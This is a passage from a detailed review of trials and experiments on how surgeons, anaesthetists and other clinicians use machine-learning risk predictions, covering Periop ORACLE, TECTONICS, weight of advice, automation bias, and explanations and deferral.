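The randomised trial Periop ORACLE, described earlier, tested a model's estimates in a working hospital. Anaesthesia clinicians in a telemedicine room rated patients' risks with or without the model's predictions. Fritz, King and colleagues published the results in *Effect of machine learning models on clinician prediction of postoperative complications* (2024). They analysed 5,071 patients assessed by 89 clinicians. Of these patients, 98 died within 30 days and 450 had acute kidney injury within a week.

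| | Death | Acute kidney injury |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, unaided clinicians | 0.780 | 0.688 |
| AUROC, aided clinicians | 0.793 | 0.734 |
| Difference (95% confidence interval) | 0.013 (−0.070 to 0.097) | 0.046 (−0.003 to 0.091) |
| Agreement with the model, unaided (weighted kappa) | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Agreement with the model, aided (weighted kappa) | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| AUROC, model alone in earlier patients | 0.91 | 0.90 |

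Weighted kappa measures how well two sets of ratings agree, giving partial credit for near misses. It is 0 when they agree no more than by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Clinicians who saw the predictions agreed with the model considerably more, but their ranking of patients did not improve significantly for either outcome.

The result for death is inconclusive. Before the trial, Fritz and colleagues chose 0.07 as the smallest difference in AUROC that would matter clinically. The confidence interval runs from −0.07 to above 0.07. The model's predictions may therefore have helped clinicians by a meaningful amount, made no difference, or hindered them by about the smallest amount that would matter.

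The published paper concludes that machine-learning assistance did not improve clinicians' performance. An earlier version, *Effect of Machine Learning on Anaesthesiology Clinician Prediction of Postoperative Complications* (2024), reports only that the difference in performance was not statistically significant. The earlier wording is better because the trial could not rule out an improvement of nearly 0.10.

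The trial reached its planned sample size, but the clinicians predicted less well than expected. The planners had assumed an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.91, where estimates are more precise than near 0.78. Judging by the width of the final interval, a trial would need about 15,000 patients, roughly three times as many, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.07.

The evidence of benefit is stronger for kidney injury. The best estimate is that aided clinicians ranked about five more pairs of patients correctly in every 100, and the confidence interval rules out more than a trivial amount of harm. The result was still not statistically significant (P = 0.06). Because the researchers tested two main outcomes, their plan required the stronger result to reach P < 0.025.

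The trial may also understate how much the predictions can help a clinician who reads them. In the main analysis, the researchers planned to count every review in the group the software assigned it to, even if the clinician never opened the display. This is the right way to estimate the effect of offering the display, but each unopened display makes the two groups more alike.

### How far the aided clinicians fell short of the model

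The figures for the model alone come from 16,891 patients at the same hospital, whose data the researchers had held back when they retrained the model on operations from 2018 to 2020. If the model performed as well in the trial, the aided clinicians scored lower than it did by about 0.12 for death and 0.17 for kidney injury. The hospital would then have ranked patients much better by using the model's percentages unchanged.

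The true gap may be smaller. The clinicians chose from only five risk levels, which lowered their AUROC by creating ties, whereas there were few ties among the model's percentages. A fairer comparison would group the model's predictions into the same five levels before calculating its AUROC.

The kappas also suggest that the model was less accurate in the trial than in the earlier patients. Aided clinicians agreed closely with it about kidney injury (kappa 0.79), so if its AUROC had been 0.90, theirs should have been well above 0.734. The five-point scale may explain part of the gap, as may disagreements that happened to involve the patients who were injured. But models often become less accurate in new patients.

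### Did clinicians stick to their own predictions?

Rohatgi and Mathur say the result was disappointing because clinicians "anchored to their own predictions", that is, they formed a view of the patient and then adjusted it too little when they saw the model's estimate.

The rise in agreement shows that this is at most partly true. If clinicians had ignored the display, they would have agreed with the model equally often in both groups. Seeing it removed about a third of the disagreement beyond chance for death and more than half for kidney injury. The earlier version of the paper reports evidence that the models influenced clinicians' predictions.

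Clinicians may still have adjusted their predictions too little after seeing the model's estimate, especially when predicting death. The ratings cannot show whether they did, because clinicians recorded only one per case and none before seeing the estimate. But the review form also included questions about whether the model agreed with the clinician's previous opinion and whether the display had changed it. It would support Rohatgi and Mathur's explanation if clinicians often reported disagreeing with the model and keeping their original view in cases where the model turned out to be right.

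Agreement can also rise without improving the ranking. Suppose seeing the model's estimate leads clinicians to move 200 patients from "average risk" to "low risk", and four of those patients die, the same 2% death rate as in the whole trial. The clinicians now agree with the model more often but are no better at separating patients who die from those who survive. Because so few patients died, kappa mostly reflects how clinicians rated survivors, whereas every pair of patients compared in the AUROC includes one of the 98 who died.

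Clinicians may also have applied what they learned from the display to their unaided reviews. These explanations can all be true. The trial shows that clinicians paid attention to the model, but not whether they followed it in the right cases.

### Does a different estimate change the decision to operate?

A model may change a surgeon's estimate of risk without changing the surgeon's recommendation. In *Impact of a Risk Calculator on Risk Perception and Surgical Decision Making*, Sacks and colleagues (2016) gave American surgeons four written cases in which the best treatment was uncertain, and randomised them to see the cases alone or with figures from a risk calculator. Surgeons who saw the figures gave estimates of operative risk that were closer to the calculator's and varied less, but on average they were no more or less likely to recommend an operation.

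This is surprising because, in the study of 767 surgeons described earlier, those who thought surgery was riskier were much less likely to recommend it. If their estimates had determined their recommendations, changing the estimates should have changed the recommendations. Perhaps some surgeons first decide whether to operate, based on their training or local custom, and then judge the risk to fit that decision. Seeing a calculator's estimate would then change the number they give without changing the reason for their choice.

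The calculator also gave surgeons only part of the information they needed to decide. A surgeon who learns that an operation is safer than expected may still think that antibiotics or waiting would be safer. Average willingness to operate could also have stayed the same because some surgeons became more willing and others less.

Written cases are also limited because a surgeon who recommends an operation on paper doesn't have to perform it or talk to the family afterwards. The experiment is good evidence that a calculator can bring surgeons' estimates closer together, but weaker evidence that real decisions would stay the same.

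### TECTONICS

TECTONICS, the trial that contained Periop ORACLE, measured patients' outcomes. *Effect of telemedicine support for intraoperative anaesthesia care on postoperative outcomes* (King, Fritz and colleagues, 2025) reports on 71,927 patients who had surgery between July 2019 and January 2023. The researchers randomised operating theatres to usual care or to support from the telemedicine room, where clinicians reviewed patients' records, watched for alerts and advised the anaesthesia staff. These clinicians also had a display of machine-learning predictions.

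| Outcome | Telemedicine support | Usual care | Relative risk (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death within 30 days | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.01 (0.87–1.16) |
| Respiratory failure | 3.2% | 3.2% | 0.98 (0.88–1.09) |
| Acute kidney injury | 7.0% | 7.1% | 0.99 (0.92–1.06) |
| Delirium in intensive care | 32.6% | 32.1% | 1.02 (0.94–1.10) |

None of the four outcomes improved. The result for the service as a whole is much more precise than ORACLE's. The interval for death rules out a reduction of more than 13%, or about two deaths per 1,000 operations, and the interval for kidney injury rules out a reduction of more than 8%.

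The trial is less informative about the patients whom the service reached. Telemedicine clinicians reviewed about a third of the cases in the support group (11,812 of 35,302) and sent alerts about 2,044 patients. If the reviews prevented 15% of deaths among the patients reviewed, and those patients had an average risk, overall mortality would have fallen by only about 5%, which the trial could easily have missed.

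The telemedicine clinicians also had to persuade staff in the operating theatre to follow their advice. In a sample of cases the researchers checked, staff followed about half of the recommendations. The telemedicine clinicians contacted usual-care theatres too when they saw a patient in immediate danger, because it would have been unethical not to. The trial therefore could not measure the benefit of the warnings most likely to save a life.

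In TECTONICS, the telemedicine clinicians reviewed some patients in both groups, and the main difference was whether they passed on their advice. The trial therefore did not compare patients whose clinicians saw the model's predictions with patients whose clinicians didn't. It shows that a hospital can install a model and employ specialists to act on its predictions without measurably improving patients' outcomes, but it does not show that the predictions were useless.

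### Why a better estimate may not help the patient

A more accurate estimate helps a patient only if it changes what somebody does and the change works. Many corrections don't affect decisions because they leave the patient's risk on the same side of a decision threshold. If a hospital reserves critical care beds for patients with a risk of at least 5%, correcting an estimate from 2% to 4% doesn't change where the patient goes.

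The decision can also depend on how far the clinician moves towards the model's estimate. Suppose an anaesthetist estimates a patient's risk at 3% and the model's estimate is 8%. An anaesthetist who moves 40% of the way towards the model's estimate reaches 5% and books the bed, while one who moves 20% of the way reaches 4% and does not.

The decision to operate also depends on the risk without surgery. If a patient with a perforated bowel will probably die without an operation and wants one, the decision may be the same whether the operation's risk of death is 40% or 60%. A better score also would not remove the frailty and multiple illnesses that teams in the emergency laparotomy audit often gave as reasons not to operate.

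Timing also limits what clinicians can do. ORACLE's clinicians made their predictions after surgery had begun, too late to cancel it or choose a smaller procedure. They could still recommend changes to the anaesthetic or to care afterwards. Fritz and colleagues give the example of low blood pressure during surgery, a risk factor for death and kidney injury that the anaesthetist can control. A patient's age cannot be changed, even when it is the main reason for a high predicted risk.

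Abraham, Bartek and colleagues (2023), in *Integrating machine learning predictions for perioperative risk management*, interviewed 17 clinicians about a display of predicted complications. The model's estimates mostly matched the clinicians' own rankings of the risks, so they added little information about which complications to expect. Clinicians still thought the display could speed up the handover from the operating theatre to intensive care and remind staff of a particular patient's risks. They wanted it to show which risks they could reduce, and how. Rohatgi and Mathur similarly argue that hospitals need treatment pathways and staff for the patients a model identifies.

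Acting on predictions can also waste effort on false alarms. In the earlier patients from St Louis, the area under the precision-recall curve for death was 0.27. This means roughly that one in four flagged patients died, averaged over looser and stricter thresholds. If staff have time to review only a few patients, reviewing the other three can take time away from people who need it.

Showing clinicians a model's estimate can help them recognise more patients at risk but barely reduce mortality, because some of the benefit is lost at each later stage. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 surgical patients would die, and that seeing the estimate helps clinicians recognise 20 more of them in advance. Staff change the care of 10 of those 20, and the change saves two, so mortality falls from 2.00% to 1.98%. A trial would need more than seven million patients in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting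 that difference.

Those two lives would still matter, and the better estimates might matter too. A patient who hears that the risk of death is 5% when it is really 15% cannot give properly informed consent, even if they would have agreed to surgery at either figure. A hospital that adopts a model to improve consent should check whether patients hear more accurate figures, which none of the trials described here measured.

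### Trials in progress

Bedford and colleagues wrote in 2024 that researchers had not yet consistently shown that machine-learning risk models are clinically useful. The large TECTONICS trial has since reported a null result for patients' outcomes. Two registered trials are designed to test more directly whether a model's output changes care.

*Prediction of Acute Kidney Injury (AKI) After Surgery* describes a three-arm trial at the University of California, San Francisco. One arm hides the model's score from clinicians, one shows it, and one shows it with an alert. The researchers will measure kidney injury and whether clinicians follow preventive steps, such as controlling blood sugar and avoiding drugs that harm the kidneys. If care improves only in the arm with the alert, that would suggest clinicians need a prompt to act more than they need the score. If clinicians take the steps more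 often but kidney injury doesn't fall, the problem would be the steps themselves.

Singapore General Hospital's trial, *Impact of Machine Learning-based Clinician Decision Support Algorithms in Perioperative Care*, is registered as not yet recruiting, with a planned enrolment of 9,200 patients. If the trial had two equal arms and 2% of patients died under usual care, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality to about 1.3%. The model's advice would have to prevent more than a third of deaths to have that effect, so the trial is more likely to detect changes in common complications or in patients' care.

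## Relying too much or too little on the model

A clinician who sees a model's estimate has to decide how much to rely on it, and the right amount varies from patient to patient. Periop ORACLE could not show whether clinicians relied on the model too much or too little, because it did not record their own estimates before they saw the model's. Most of the evidence on these mistakes comes from other branches of medicine.

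### Weight of advice

Researchers measure how far someone follows advice with this ratio:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (model's estimate − first estimate)

Suppose a surgeon first puts a patient's risk of death at 4%, sees that the model's estimate is 12%, and settles on 6%. The weight the surgeon gave the model's estimate is (6 − 4)/(12 − 4) = 0.25. A weight of 0 means the surgeon ignored the model, and 1 means the surgeon adopted its estimate. The weight is negative if the surgeon moves away from the model's estimate, and undefined if the two estimates were the same at the start. It also depends on the scale used, and would be 0.36 in this example if calculated in log odds.

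The patient's outcome cannot show whether 0.25 was the right weight, because either 4% or 12% will look best afterwards even if the true risk was exactly 6%. If the patient dies, 12% was the closest of the three estimates, and the surgeon seems to have adjusted too little. If the patient survives, 4% was the closest, and the surgeon seems wrong to have adjusted at all.

Many cases together can show it. If 1,000 patients had the same pair of estimates and 60 died, 6% was right on average, and so was a weight of 0.25. If 100 died, the best weight was 0.75. When the estimates differ from patient to patient, the best single weight is:

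w = Σ(m − f)(y − f) / Σ(m − f)²

Here f is the first estimate, m is the model's, and y is 1 for a death and 0 for a survival. This weight would have given the lowest Brier score. Estimating it takes a lot of data. With 1,000 patients and 60 deaths, the 95% confidence interval around a weight of 0.25 runs from about 0.07 to 0.43. If f and m typically differed by 2 percentage points instead of 8, the same precision would require about 16 times as many patients.

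Underreliance alone can explain why aided clinicians improve but still predict worse than the model. In the earlier weighted-average example, the ideal weights were 0.20 on the clinician's own estimate and 0.80 on the model's, so the ideal weight of advice was 0.80. A clinician who moved only a quarter of the way towards the model's prediction would reduce their error variance from 2.25 to about 1.55, which is still higher than the model's variance of 1.

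A surgeon can also give the model a sensible weight on average but rely on it for the wrong patients. A surgeon who adopts the model's estimate for half of all patients and ignores it for the rest has an average weight of 0.5, even if they adopt it in exactly the cases where they have decisive information that the model lacks.

### How reliance goes wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's output without enough checking. In one form, a clinician treats a wrong prediction as conclusive and discounts evidence against it. This may have happened in Kingwell's spinal surgery study, where the model's wrong prediction about a 58-year-old smoker roughly halved the share of correct answers.

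In the other form, the clinician misses something because the model did not flag it. For example, a display might list the risks of pneumonia and kidney injury but not stroke. An anaesthetist who works down the list may never ask about the patient's brief loss of speech last month.

Anchoring means staying too close to whichever number came first. Suppose two surgeons assess the same 70-year-old, whose risk according to SORT is 3.2%, and both learn that the patient cannot climb a flight of stairs. One writes down 10% before looking at SORT, then lowers the estimate to 8%. The other looks at SORT first and goes up only to 5%. They have the same facts and model, so at least one of them is wrong, but we cannot tell which from their estimates. The weight of advice can be calculated only for the first surgeon, because the second never recorded an unaided estimate.

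Some people discount a model's advice after seeing it make a mistake, which Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) called algorithm aversion. In their experiments, people who had watched a formula make errors were less willing to use it, even when they had also seen it beat a human forecaster. Suppose a model gives a surgical patient a 2% risk of death and the patient dies. The surgeon then barely adjusts their own estimates towards the model's for the next six months. Yet if the model is well calibrated, about two in every 100 such patients die, so one death is hardly evidence against it. The surgeon would have a better reason to discount the model if they found a flaw that could explain the low estimate, such as a missing input for cirrhosis, and then only for patients with cirrhosis.

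Clinicians can also count the same evidence twice. Suppose the average patient has a 2% risk of death and kidney failure triples the odds. The surgeon's and the model's estimates both account for a patient's kidney failure and nothing else unusual, so both are about 6%. The combined estimate should also be about 6%. A surgeon who treats the model's estimate as new evidence triples the odds again and ends up at about 16%.

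These mistakes can partly cancel out. Double counting makes an estimate too extreme, while anchoring on one's own estimate keeps the surgeon from adjusting it enough, so a surgeon who does both may reach roughly the right number by luck.

### Deliberately biased models

The most direct test of automation bias comes from Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The participants read cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They assessed two cases without a model, then six with a model's predictions. For three of the six, the researchers used a deliberately biased model. A random half of the participants also saw an explanation of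 each prediction.

Unaided accuracy was 73.0%. The table gives the change from that baseline in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| | Prediction only | Prediction with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

When predictions came without explanations, bad advice lowered clinicians' accuracy about four times as much as good advice raised it. On these figures, a hospital that showed clinicians such predictions would lower their accuracy overall if more than about one in five were as bad as the biased model's. That threshold is uncertain, ranging from 4% to 32% across the confidence interval for the gain from good advice.

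A surgical model could be biased in a similar way if it were consistently wrong about one kind of patient, such as people transferred from other hospitals. Surgeons may find its mistakes harder to catch than these clinicians did, because a clinician can sometimes recognise a wrong diagnosis from the X-ray or the examination, but a surgeon can't tell from anything about a patient that a predicted risk of 4% should have been 8%. The mistakes may also do less damage, since many would leave the patient on the same side of any decision threshold.

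### Experts who gain too little

Clinicians can also fail to use correct advice. In *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy* (Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues, 2025), 51 American cancer specialists estimated how many months three invented patients with advanced lung cancer would live, then estimated again after seeing a prediction from a hypothetical algorithm. The researchers counted an estimate as accurate if it fell within 33% of a reference value, which they took from a published prognostic index and adjusted after consulting specialists.

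Accuracy rose from 54.9% to about 76%, but the advice was never wrong because the researchers had built it around the reference value. The experiment therefore cannot test overreliance. It does show underreliance, because some doctors who saw a correct range of months still gave an estimate outside the accepted limits.

The wording of the advice made a large difference. Accuracy rose by 27 percentage points when the doctors saw a range of months, and by 33 points when they also read how the patient compared with others in their practice. The comparison alone, such as "a poor prognosis", raised accuracy by only 2 points, which could easily be chance. A surgical display that labels a patient "high risk" may likewise do little to help a surgeon who has to give the patient a percentage. Better estimates did not change the doctors' recommendations about palliative care or end-of-life planning.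 Sacks and colleagues found much the same for surgeons' recommendations to operate.

In the radiology experiment mentioned earlier, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*) studied 227 professional radiologists to find out why experts gain so little. The radiologists read chest X-rays with or without an AI system's predictions, and with or without the patient's clinical history. The AI system used only the X-ray. The researchers treated the average opinion of five chest specialists as the correct answer.

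The AI system had an AUROC of 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. A regression that combined its predictions with the radiologists' unaided estimates reached 0.88, so combining the two could produce better predictions than the AI system alone. But seeing the AI system's predictions did not make the radiologists more accurate on average, even though it reduced the gap between their estimates and the system's by 18%. Seeing the clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4%.

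Radiologists became more accurate when the AI system gave a probability close to zero, and less accurate when it gave a mid-range probability. Its advice also helped radiologists who had been unsure, but reduced the accuracy of those who had been confident that the disease was absent.

Agarwal and colleagues explain this pattern with a formula for how people update their beliefs:

log odds after advice = b × (evidence from the AI system) + d × (log odds before advice)

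An ideal reader would have b and d both equal to 1, and would count only the AI system's evidence that they did not already have. The radiologists' d was close to 1, but their b was lower, so they gave the AI system too little weight. They also double-counted evidence by treating the AI system's as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray. The researchers show that someone who only underweights advice still gains from it, or at least loses nothing. The advice was harmful for some patients because of the double counting.

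Carelessness does not seem to explain these mistakes. The radiologists had to pass a comprehension test, and they studied fifty example cases with the AI system's output. Some could earn a bonus for accuracy, but the bonus made no significant difference.

Surgeons probably make both mistakes too, but we can't tell from the radiologists' figures how large those mistakes would be. It is also unclear which surgical predictions correspond to the ones that helped radiologists. Most surgical patients have a low predicted risk, similar to the probabilities near zero in the radiology experiment. But a radiologist judges whether a disease is already present, while a surgeon has to predict a future outcome, and even a correct estimate of a 2% risk of death leaves it uncertain whether that patient will live.

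### Averages over many experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments from medicine and many other fields. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g) better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

The result depended strongly on who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI system, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI system was better, the combination fell short of it (g = −0.54). One research team found both patterns with the same experimental design:

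| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust a model's advice. If so, a surgeon using a risk tool would usually do worse than the tool alone, because these tools tend to rank patients by risk better than surgeons do. But the margin is often small, and a surgeon who is worse overall may still judge certain patients better than the tool does.

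Some of the shortfall also has a statistical cause. If researchers wait until after the experiment to choose the higher of two scores as the target for the combination, the target will sometimes be too high because of luck. The results also varied so much between experiments that the average is a poor guide to any particular tool. Some participants were doctors, but others were students or online workers.

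The same researchers later published a successor, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, in which AI agents search for new papers and extract the results. It covers 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers and shows nearly the same pattern. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.35). Only 171 of the comparisons could be used for the second figure. The researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some extraction errors may remain.

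This newer analysis includes only generative AI, not simple predictive models, so it is relevant to a language model that reads surgical notes but not to SORT. It matters here mainly because it shows that more capable AI has not removed the problem.

### Loss of skill

Relying on a model may also affect how well clinicians judge risk without it. A surgeon who reads a model's estimate before every operation gets less practice at weighing the facts, and may stop asking questions whose answers never seem to change the estimate. *Advancing a Hybrid Decision-Making Model in Anesthesiology* (Duarte-Medrano, Nuño-Lámbarri and colleagues, 2025) lists overreliance and the need to maintain clinical skills among the concerns about AI in airway management, but gives no data on either.

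The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies that doctors did without AI at four Polish centres, in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced an AI system that highlights possible growths. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

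A fall of that size would matter to patients, but the study design cannot show that the AI system caused it. There were no comparison centres without the system, so anything else that changed between the two periods could be responsible. The centres did many more colonoscopies in the second period, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The patients may also have differed. Even if the system was the cause, three months is a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have become less attentive after getting used to the system pointing things out, which might be easier to reverse.

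The result may not apply to surgery, because finding a growth on a moving image depends on constant attention, whereas a surgeon estimates risk once, from facts gathered over days. A hospital could test for the problem directly by hiding the model's estimate for a random sample of patients and tracking the accuracy of surgeons' unaided estimates over several years. It would need to compare that accuracy with the accuracy of estimates at hospitals that have no model.

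Hybrid prediction is particularly vulnerable to this kind of drift because it depends on clinicians avoiding some of the model's errors. In the earlier weighted-average example, the best combination had an error variance 8% lower than the model's. If clinicians' unaided estimates drift halfway towards the model's and the hospital keeps the old weights, that reduction shrinks to 6%. It disappears if the clinicians end up repeating the model's estimates.

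An ordinary audit would not reveal the loss. In the same example, the clinicians' own error variance falls from 2.25 to 1.11 as their estimates move halfway towards the model's, because the model is more accurate than they were. The hospital would see its clinicians' predictions improve while they added less to the combined prediction.

If every clinician's estimates drifted by the same known amount, a new regression could correct for it by changing the weights, but it could not restore information that clinicians no longer collect. SORT-2 has this weakness because its coefficients come from teams that reported using no risk tool. If clinicians stop asking how far a patient can walk because SORT does not use the answer, the risk bands they choose will add little to SORT.

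### Recording an estimate first

The simplest safeguard is for clinicians to write down their own estimate before they see the model's. The hospital can then calculate the weight of advice and check whether clinicians' unaided judgement is changing over time. It can also use these independent estimates in a formula such as SORT-2.

There is less evidence that making a first estimate before seeing the prediction makes the final estimate more accurate. Parikh and colleagues asked every doctor for a first estimate, so they couldn't compare them with doctors who hadn't made one. The radiology experiment comes closer to testing this. In one of its three designs, radiologists read all their cases unaided before seeing any predictions, while in the others the order varied. Agarwal and colleagues found no evidence that the order affected diagnostic quality, so committing to an answer first seems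 neither to have prevented the mistakes nor to have made them much worse.

Clinicians may exaggerate their estimate if they know that a formula will use it, as they may with SORT-2. Agarwal and colleagues leave this possibility for future work.

### Prompts about facts the model lacks

A display could remind surgeons which facts the model did not receive. In *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (2023), Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues tested such reminders with 664 members of the public who predicted house prices. Participants saw a model's prediction and facts about each house, some of which the model did not have. They practised on 12 houses, learning the real price each time, and then predicted the prices of 12 more without feedback.

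Participants who saw reminders during the test were more likely to combine the model's prediction with their own judgement, but their predictions were not more accurate. They may have had little room to improve, because participants in every group already predicted better than the model alone.

A general warning that a model lacks some facts may make people's predictions worse. This happened when less experienced participants learned about the missing facts only during practice. Their predictions worsened less if they also saw, for each house, exactly which facts were missing. Perhaps the general warning gave them a reason to distrust the model without showing them when to do so.

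For surgery, this suggests listing what the model leaves out beside its estimate ("does not include frailty, cirrhosis or walking distance") instead of giving a general warning to use clinical judgement. The list would support the earlier rule that surgeons should accept the model's estimate unless they can name a fact it did not receive. But this experiment involved house prices and mostly untrained people, and the prompts did not make anyone more accurate.

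### Stated uncertainty and explanations

Telling clinicians when a model is unsure about a patient may not help them. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that showing the AI system's confidence made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. In an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists saw the AI system's predictions as probabilities. They could tell from a value near 50% that the system had little to offer, but its advice still made their assessments worse in those cases.

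A stricter approach limits the clinician's choice. De Toni, Okati and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets*, describe systems that give a short list of possible answers instead of one. The developers run the model on cases with known answers and use the results to set a cut-off so that the list contains the right answer about, say, 90% of the time. The expert has to choose from the list. De Toni and colleagues cite a large human study in which experts did worse when they could choose an answer outside the list, because they did so more often when the list contained the right answer than when it didn't.

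This does not transfer easily to surgical risk. A patient either dies or survives, so a list that contains both outcomes is useless. A hospital could instead require surgeons to stay within a range around the model's estimate, but this would stop them from making a large correction when they have decisive information that the model lacks. Ranges like those from RUNE, the emergency laparotomy model, seem more useful as a sign that data are missing, provided surgeons remain free to give estimates outside them.

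Explanations have also helped less than their advocates hoped. In the 2023 respiratory failure experiment, each explanation was a heat map marking the areas of the X-ray the model based its prediction on, according to University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. With the biased model, clinicians who saw the heat maps were 2.3 percentage points more accurate than those who did not. The confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the maps may have helped a little or not at all.

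*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* summarises a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw an AI system's predictions, and to 88.5% when they also saw an explanation, but the gain from adding the explanation was not statistically significant. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, a study of diagnosing genetic syndromes from photographs, wrong predictions lowered participants' confidence slightly more when an explanation came with them. This is only weak evidence in favour of explanations, because the margins of error were large.

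The two meta-analyses by Vaccaro and colleagues differ on whether explanations help. The 2024 analysis found no significant effect, while the 2026 analysis found that people gained more from AI when it gave explanations (p = 0.002). Generative AI can explain its answers in words, which may be more useful than a heat map. But the experiments with explanations may also have differed from the rest in other ways. A larger gain over people working alone also does not show that people had learned to reject bad advice, because a persuasive explanation could make them follow good and bad advice alike.

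Surgical models at least use inputs that clinicians understand. If an explanation lists age, sepsis and ASA class, an anaesthetist can see that the estimate already includes their own assessment of the patient, through the ASA class. None of these experiments tested whether seeing this makes anaesthetists less likely to count that assessment twice.

### Feedback on outcomes

Clinicians could learn how much weight a model deserves if they saw how their adjustments turned out. A hospital could show each surgeon the patients for whom the surgeon's estimate departed from the model's, along with both estimates and the number of deaths. Surgeons' unaided predictions improved after detailed feedback in an uncontrolled study by Woodfield, Sagar and colleagues. No experiment described here tested whether outcome feedback helps clinicians use a model's advice better.

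Clinicians who have used decision support tools before may be less misled by wrong predictions. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) reports a later experiment on respiratory failure, in which wrong predictions reduced accuracy by 9 percentage points among clinicians who had used such tools and by 12 points among those who had not. The difference is small, and the experienced group also included more physicians and older clinicians.

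A surgeon who does 200 operations a year would need five years to collect the 1,000 cases in the weight-of-advice example, and even that many cases left a wide interval. Pooling cases across a department or using common complications would be faster. Pooled feedback could show whether surgeons usually move too little towards the model's prediction, but not which surgeons have better judgement.

### Letting the model or the clinician decide alone

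If clinicians are bad at combining a model's estimate with other evidence, a hospital could let the model decide some cases and leave others to clinicians who do not see its estimate. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that this would be best for most of the X-rays they studied. If the radiologists had combined the evidence correctly, showing them the AI system's predictions would have been better in many more cases.

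The calculation includes the cost of a radiologist's time. Saving time is a weaker argument in surgery, where a clinician has to examine the patient and discuss the risks anyway. Letting a model make the estimate alone would save only the short time a clinician takes to make one, so accuracy would have to justify it.

Few experiments have divided a task between people and AI. The 2024 meta-analysis included only three, with an average g of 0.22 compared with the better of people or AI alone (confidence interval −0.42 to 0.87). In the 2026 analysis, combinations did better when people and AI handled separate parts of a task (p = 0.031). Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis to test, because those experiments may have differed in other ways.

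The 2025 experiment by Jabbour and colleagues tested the effect of withholding a model's wrong predictions and leaving those decisions to the clinician. The 259 clinicians first treated three patients without a model and then six with one. For three of the six, the model was wrong about at least one possible cause of the respiratory failure. One group saw the wrong predictions. For the other group, the display withheld them and showed a message that the model "defers to you", alongside the model's other predictions. The table covers only the causes for which the display would withhold a prediction.

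| | No model | Wrong predictions visible | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Patients treated unnecessarily | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions stopped the unnecessary treatment but not the missed treatment. If leaving a prediction blank had no effect, the last column would match the first. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have read the blank as a sign that the condition was absent, or focused on the conditions with visible predictions. Tiredness could also explain part of the difference, because the cases without a model always came first.

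Even this partial success depended on the researchers already knowing the diagnoses, which they used to hide every wrong prediction. A system in a hospital would have to estimate which predictions were wrong without knowing the diagnoses, and would leave some wrong ones on the screen.

A surgical display could have the same effect if it showed the risks of pneumonia and kidney injury but left the risk of a heart attack blank. An anaesthetist might then prepare less carefully for a heart attack than they would without a display. It may be safer to withhold all estimates for a patient whom the model cannot assess, although this experiment did not test that.

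The result also casts doubt on calculations that assume clinicians decide as they normally would when a model defers to them. For example, Alur and colleagues calculated a policy for patients with bleeding that left only one group to physicians. Those physicians had decided without any such system, and they might have decided differently if they had known that the system had passed them the difficult patients.
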